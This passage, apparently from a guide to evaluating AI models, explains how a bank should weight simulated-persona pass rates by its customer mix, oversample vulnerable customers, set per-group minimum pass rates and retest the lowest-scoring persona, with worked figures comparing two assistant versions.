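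If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the bank needs 74 runs instead of 59. The bank should also spread the runs over several situations, because repeating the same mortgage case won't show what happens in a different one.

### Whose pass rate to report

An average pass rate depends on the mix of personas. Suppose the bank's assistant passes 60% of conversations with novices and 95% with experts. In a test with equal numbers of each, the average is 77.5%. But if 70% of the bank's customers are novices, the rate for its customers is

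$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 95\% = 70.5\%$$

The mix can even change which version looks better. Suppose a new version does slightly better with experts and slightly worse with novices:

| | Novices | Experts | Average in an even test | Average for the bank's customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60% | 95% | 77.5% | 70.5% |
| New version | 56% | 100% | 78.0% | 69.2% |

The even test favours the new version, although it would serve the bank's customers worse overall.

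The bank should weight each persona's results by that persona's share of its customers when it wants to estimate how often the assistant succeeds overall or which version will help more customers. Before launch, it can estimate these shares from records of branch and phone enquiries. Yu also suggests interviewing staff who know the customers. Weighting corrects only the mix of personas, so the bank would still have to correct for differences between simulated and real customers.

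To find failures, the bank should test rare or vulnerable customers far more often than they occur in its customer population. Suppose 2% of customers are novices with limited English. In 500 conversations that match the population, they would appear only ten times, and the margin of error on their pass rate could be as much as 30 points. With 200 conversations from this group, it would be about seven points. The bank can still give the group a weight of 2% in the overall average.

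If this group's pass rate fell from 90% to 40%, that average would drop by only one point. The bank should therefore report the result and number of runs for each persona. It should also set a minimum pass rate for the groups that bad advice could hurt most, because a slightly better answer for an expert doesn't make up for a novice putting all their savings into the mortgage.

The lowest pass rate among the nine personas may be partly luck, as with the largest gaps in PersonaChatBench. If the assistant's true pass rate were 80% with every persona and the bank ran each one 59 times, the lowest observed rate would typically be about 72%. The bank should test the persona with the lowest rate again, using new conversations, before concluding that the assistant has a problem with that kind of customer.

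After launch, the bank can compare real conversations with the simulated ones and add personas to cover whatever is missing. Yu recommends doing this continually, as customers and products change. Each new persona changes the average score, so the bank should keep the original set fixed for comparing versions of the assistant and report results for the new personas separately.
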